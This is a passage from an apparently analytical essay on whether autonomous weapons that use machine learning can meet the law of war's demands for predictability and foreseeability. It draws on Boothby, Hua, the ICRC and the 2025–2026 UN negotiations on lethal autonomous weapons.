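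Boothby warns that a system may reach the right answers in tests "for wrong reasons" and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. One example is a network that recognises tanks partly by the warm earth around them. This is a good reason to distrust test results in new conditions, but an army can do without an explanation by restricting the weapon to conditions like those in the tests.

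This is compatible with the ICRC's view that users must understand what the sensors measure, what the target profile is, and whether darkness, weather or enemy countermeasures affect performance. Version B's crew could learn most of that from a good test report, without an explanation of the network's weights.

Another objection is that "predictable" is too vague to be a legal standard. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the conference remarks quoted earlier, Conroy (2024) argues that what counts as predictable enough is probably subjective and depends on military objectives. The law of war already relies on similarly vague words, such as "excessive" and "feasible". A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia said only that the duty to do everything feasible is "high but not absolute". But commanders and lawyers have decades of practice applying those words to bombs and shells, and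 very little applying "predictable" to neural networks.

Boothby suggests that states may need to set thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses of AI. A threshold could be specific, such as "fewer than 1 wrong attack per 1,000 civilian vehicles, in daylight and without snow". This would answer the objection about vagueness, but only for states that agreed on the figure. If one state chose 0.1% and its neighbour 1%, a munition with a 0.5% error rate would be acceptable to the neighbour but not to the first state.

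Conroy also observes that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking recent harms to civilians, using AI that did exactly what they asked. That is a reason not to rely on predictability alone, but it does not weaken the case for requiring it, since other rules already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians. Conroy holds that commanders must understand enough about how and why a weapon works to be responsible for deploying it.

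The ICRC's standard may also be stricter than the one states apply to weapons they already accept. Gunners cannot say who will be near a shell when it lands, and nobody can fully explain why an exhausted soldier fires at the wrong car. Boothby replies that people can identify, understand and learn from a human mistake, but that doing the same with AI may be impossible or take too long. The difference is smaller than Boothby suggests, because investigators can replay the frame that led to version B's error, while a soldier may not remember what happened.

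States' acceptance of a weapon is also a poor guide to what the law ought to allow, since most states once accepted anti-personnel mines. It is fairer to compare a weapon with whatever else the commander could use on the same mission. Version B might be an unlawful choice if a careful drone pilot were available, but the more lawful one if the alternative were an artillery barrage.

### Weapons that change after activation

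Test results are much less useful for a weapon that keeps learning in flight. The ICRC is more concerned about opacity when a weapon's functioning can change after an attack begins, because the weapon may then use force in circumstances and ways that the user did not foresee.

Some changes after launch are predictable. Suppose a programmer makes version B lower its threshold for a dive by 0.01 every ten minutes, starting from 0.90. The crew can work out before launch that an object scoring 0.865 is safe until the fortieth minute and a target afterwards. If the munition instead adjusts its own weights using its sensor data, its response to a tractor in the fortieth minute depends on which vehicles drove past in the first thirty-nine. Nobody knows that at launch, so situational uncertainty about the traffic also causes behavioural unpredictability.

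If a munition keeps learning in flight, testers can't examine the exact network that will select the target, because it may have changed since launch. They could simulate many flights to get some idea of how much it might change. The ICRC requires a new legal review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects targets, and lawyers can't carry one out during the flight. The ICRC's argument is therefore much stronger against this kind of munition than against one with a frozen network.

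Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, nevertheless defends weapons that learn. Hua calls machine learning systems unpredictable by definition because they constantly learn, which version B does not do. But Hua argues that such weapons could process far more intelligence than people can, and faster. If so, a rule that a person must approve every attack might lead to worse decisions and more civilian deaths.

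Hua starts from the legal scholar Alan Schuller's proposal that a weapon needs no further human control while it operates if its compliance with the law is reasonably predictable. This test requires predicting whether the weapon will act lawfully, but not which actions it will take, much as an observer can expect a chess champion to win without foreseeing the moves. Hua raises the standard from reasonable to "optimal", meaning that developers should program the weapon to make compliance as likely as possible, for example by giving it the goal of minimising civilian harm.

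A munition with only that goal would never attack anything. Developers would have to weigh civilian harm against military gain, for instance with the kind of penalty described earlier. Whoever set the penalty would make part of the proportionality judgement months before the attack, without knowing the place or the target. The ICRC holds that people cannot reduce such judgements to a formula.

Hua's main example of the technology's promise is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Every game of Go has a definite winner, so the result always showed whether the program had succeeded. A weapon in flight receives no such signal about whether the people it killed were civilians.

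### What limits and tests can settle

Limits on time, area and target deal with most situational uncertainty by reducing the number of possible strikes a commander has to assess. They work much less well when the targets are people. A soldier can lose the status of a lawful target within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound, so even a fifteen-minute search is too long for the commander to judge in advance. The ICRC points out that sensors may confuse a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon. In its view, using autonomous weapons against people on a large scale could even violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

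Testing and legal review are the main ways to address behavioural unpredictability. Boothby thinks testers need a complete list of the factors that could make an AI system perform badly. Nobody can write that list for version B, so reviewers can reasonably approve it for stated conditions but not for every battlefield. No one has yet decided how low the error rate must be in those conditions.

The law on interaction effects is unsettled, because a review of one munition cannot reveal them. Boothby asks whether linked AI systems become so hard to explain that they are unlawful, and replies only that the doubts about a single system also apply to the combination. The ICRC concludes that complex swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. That conclusion seems too broad for a swarm that one army has tested as a whole, and it gives no guidance on encounters with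 enemy software, which neither side can test.

Two armies could each review their border guns carefully and still set off an escalating exchange of fire that neither had foreseen. It is unclear whether either commander would have broken any of the four rules, but such exchanges become harder to call unforeseeable as more people learn about them.

Combatants are generally criminally responsible only for consequences that were reasonably foreseeable. Hua warns that a court might find nobody guilty if a learning weapon failed in a way no one could have expected. The less a commander can foresee, the harder it is to punish the result, so the rule against launching in ignorance becomes more important.

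### The UN text and the November 2026 conference

From 2024 to 2026, a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. The GGE's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) would prohibit the use of LAWS if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances.

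The draft does not use the words "predictable" or "explainable". Its central ban concerns outcomes, so version B would satisfy it if a commander could anticipate and limit the munition's effects, even if no one could explain its scores. The draft also recommends that states limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks, test the weapons in realistic simulations, and ensure that their capabilities and limitations are understood.

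The GGE on LAWS would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. That wording may not cover a munition that learns in flight to treat tractors as tanks, because its search area, its one-hour limit and its instruction to attack armoured vehicles would all be unchanged.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The group's chair described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to an unofficial transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.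 Austria did not say which paragraphs, so the December wording may differ from the final text. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

In a session that the United Nations transcribed on 4 September, the chair also explained that whether the final text covers a weapon depends on what it can do, not what it was designed to do. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A munition sent to find any tank in an area is therefore covered, but one sent against a column that a scout has already identified may not be. This distinction roughly matches how much the user knows about the target.

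States disagree more about whether existing law already requires enough of commanders than about whether commanders must foresee a weapon's effects. Turkey said at that session that the text creates no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Turkey also read one paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised. Russia said the following week that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria wanted a protocol to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

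Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. In a working paper for the group's final session, the ICRC (2026) called the draft elements a sufficient basis for a treaty. It singled out two additions, a ban on weapons that target people and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. It did not single out a separate ban on unpredictable weapons, perhaps because the draft already prohibited use when nobody could anticipate the effects.

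The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to Jurist, they postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already governs these weapons. By the campaigners' count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block it.

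For now, each state decides in its own weapons reviews how well a commander must be able to foresee what version B will do. A state that requires an explanation of every score would reject version B, while one that accepts test results could approve it for dry fields in daylight.
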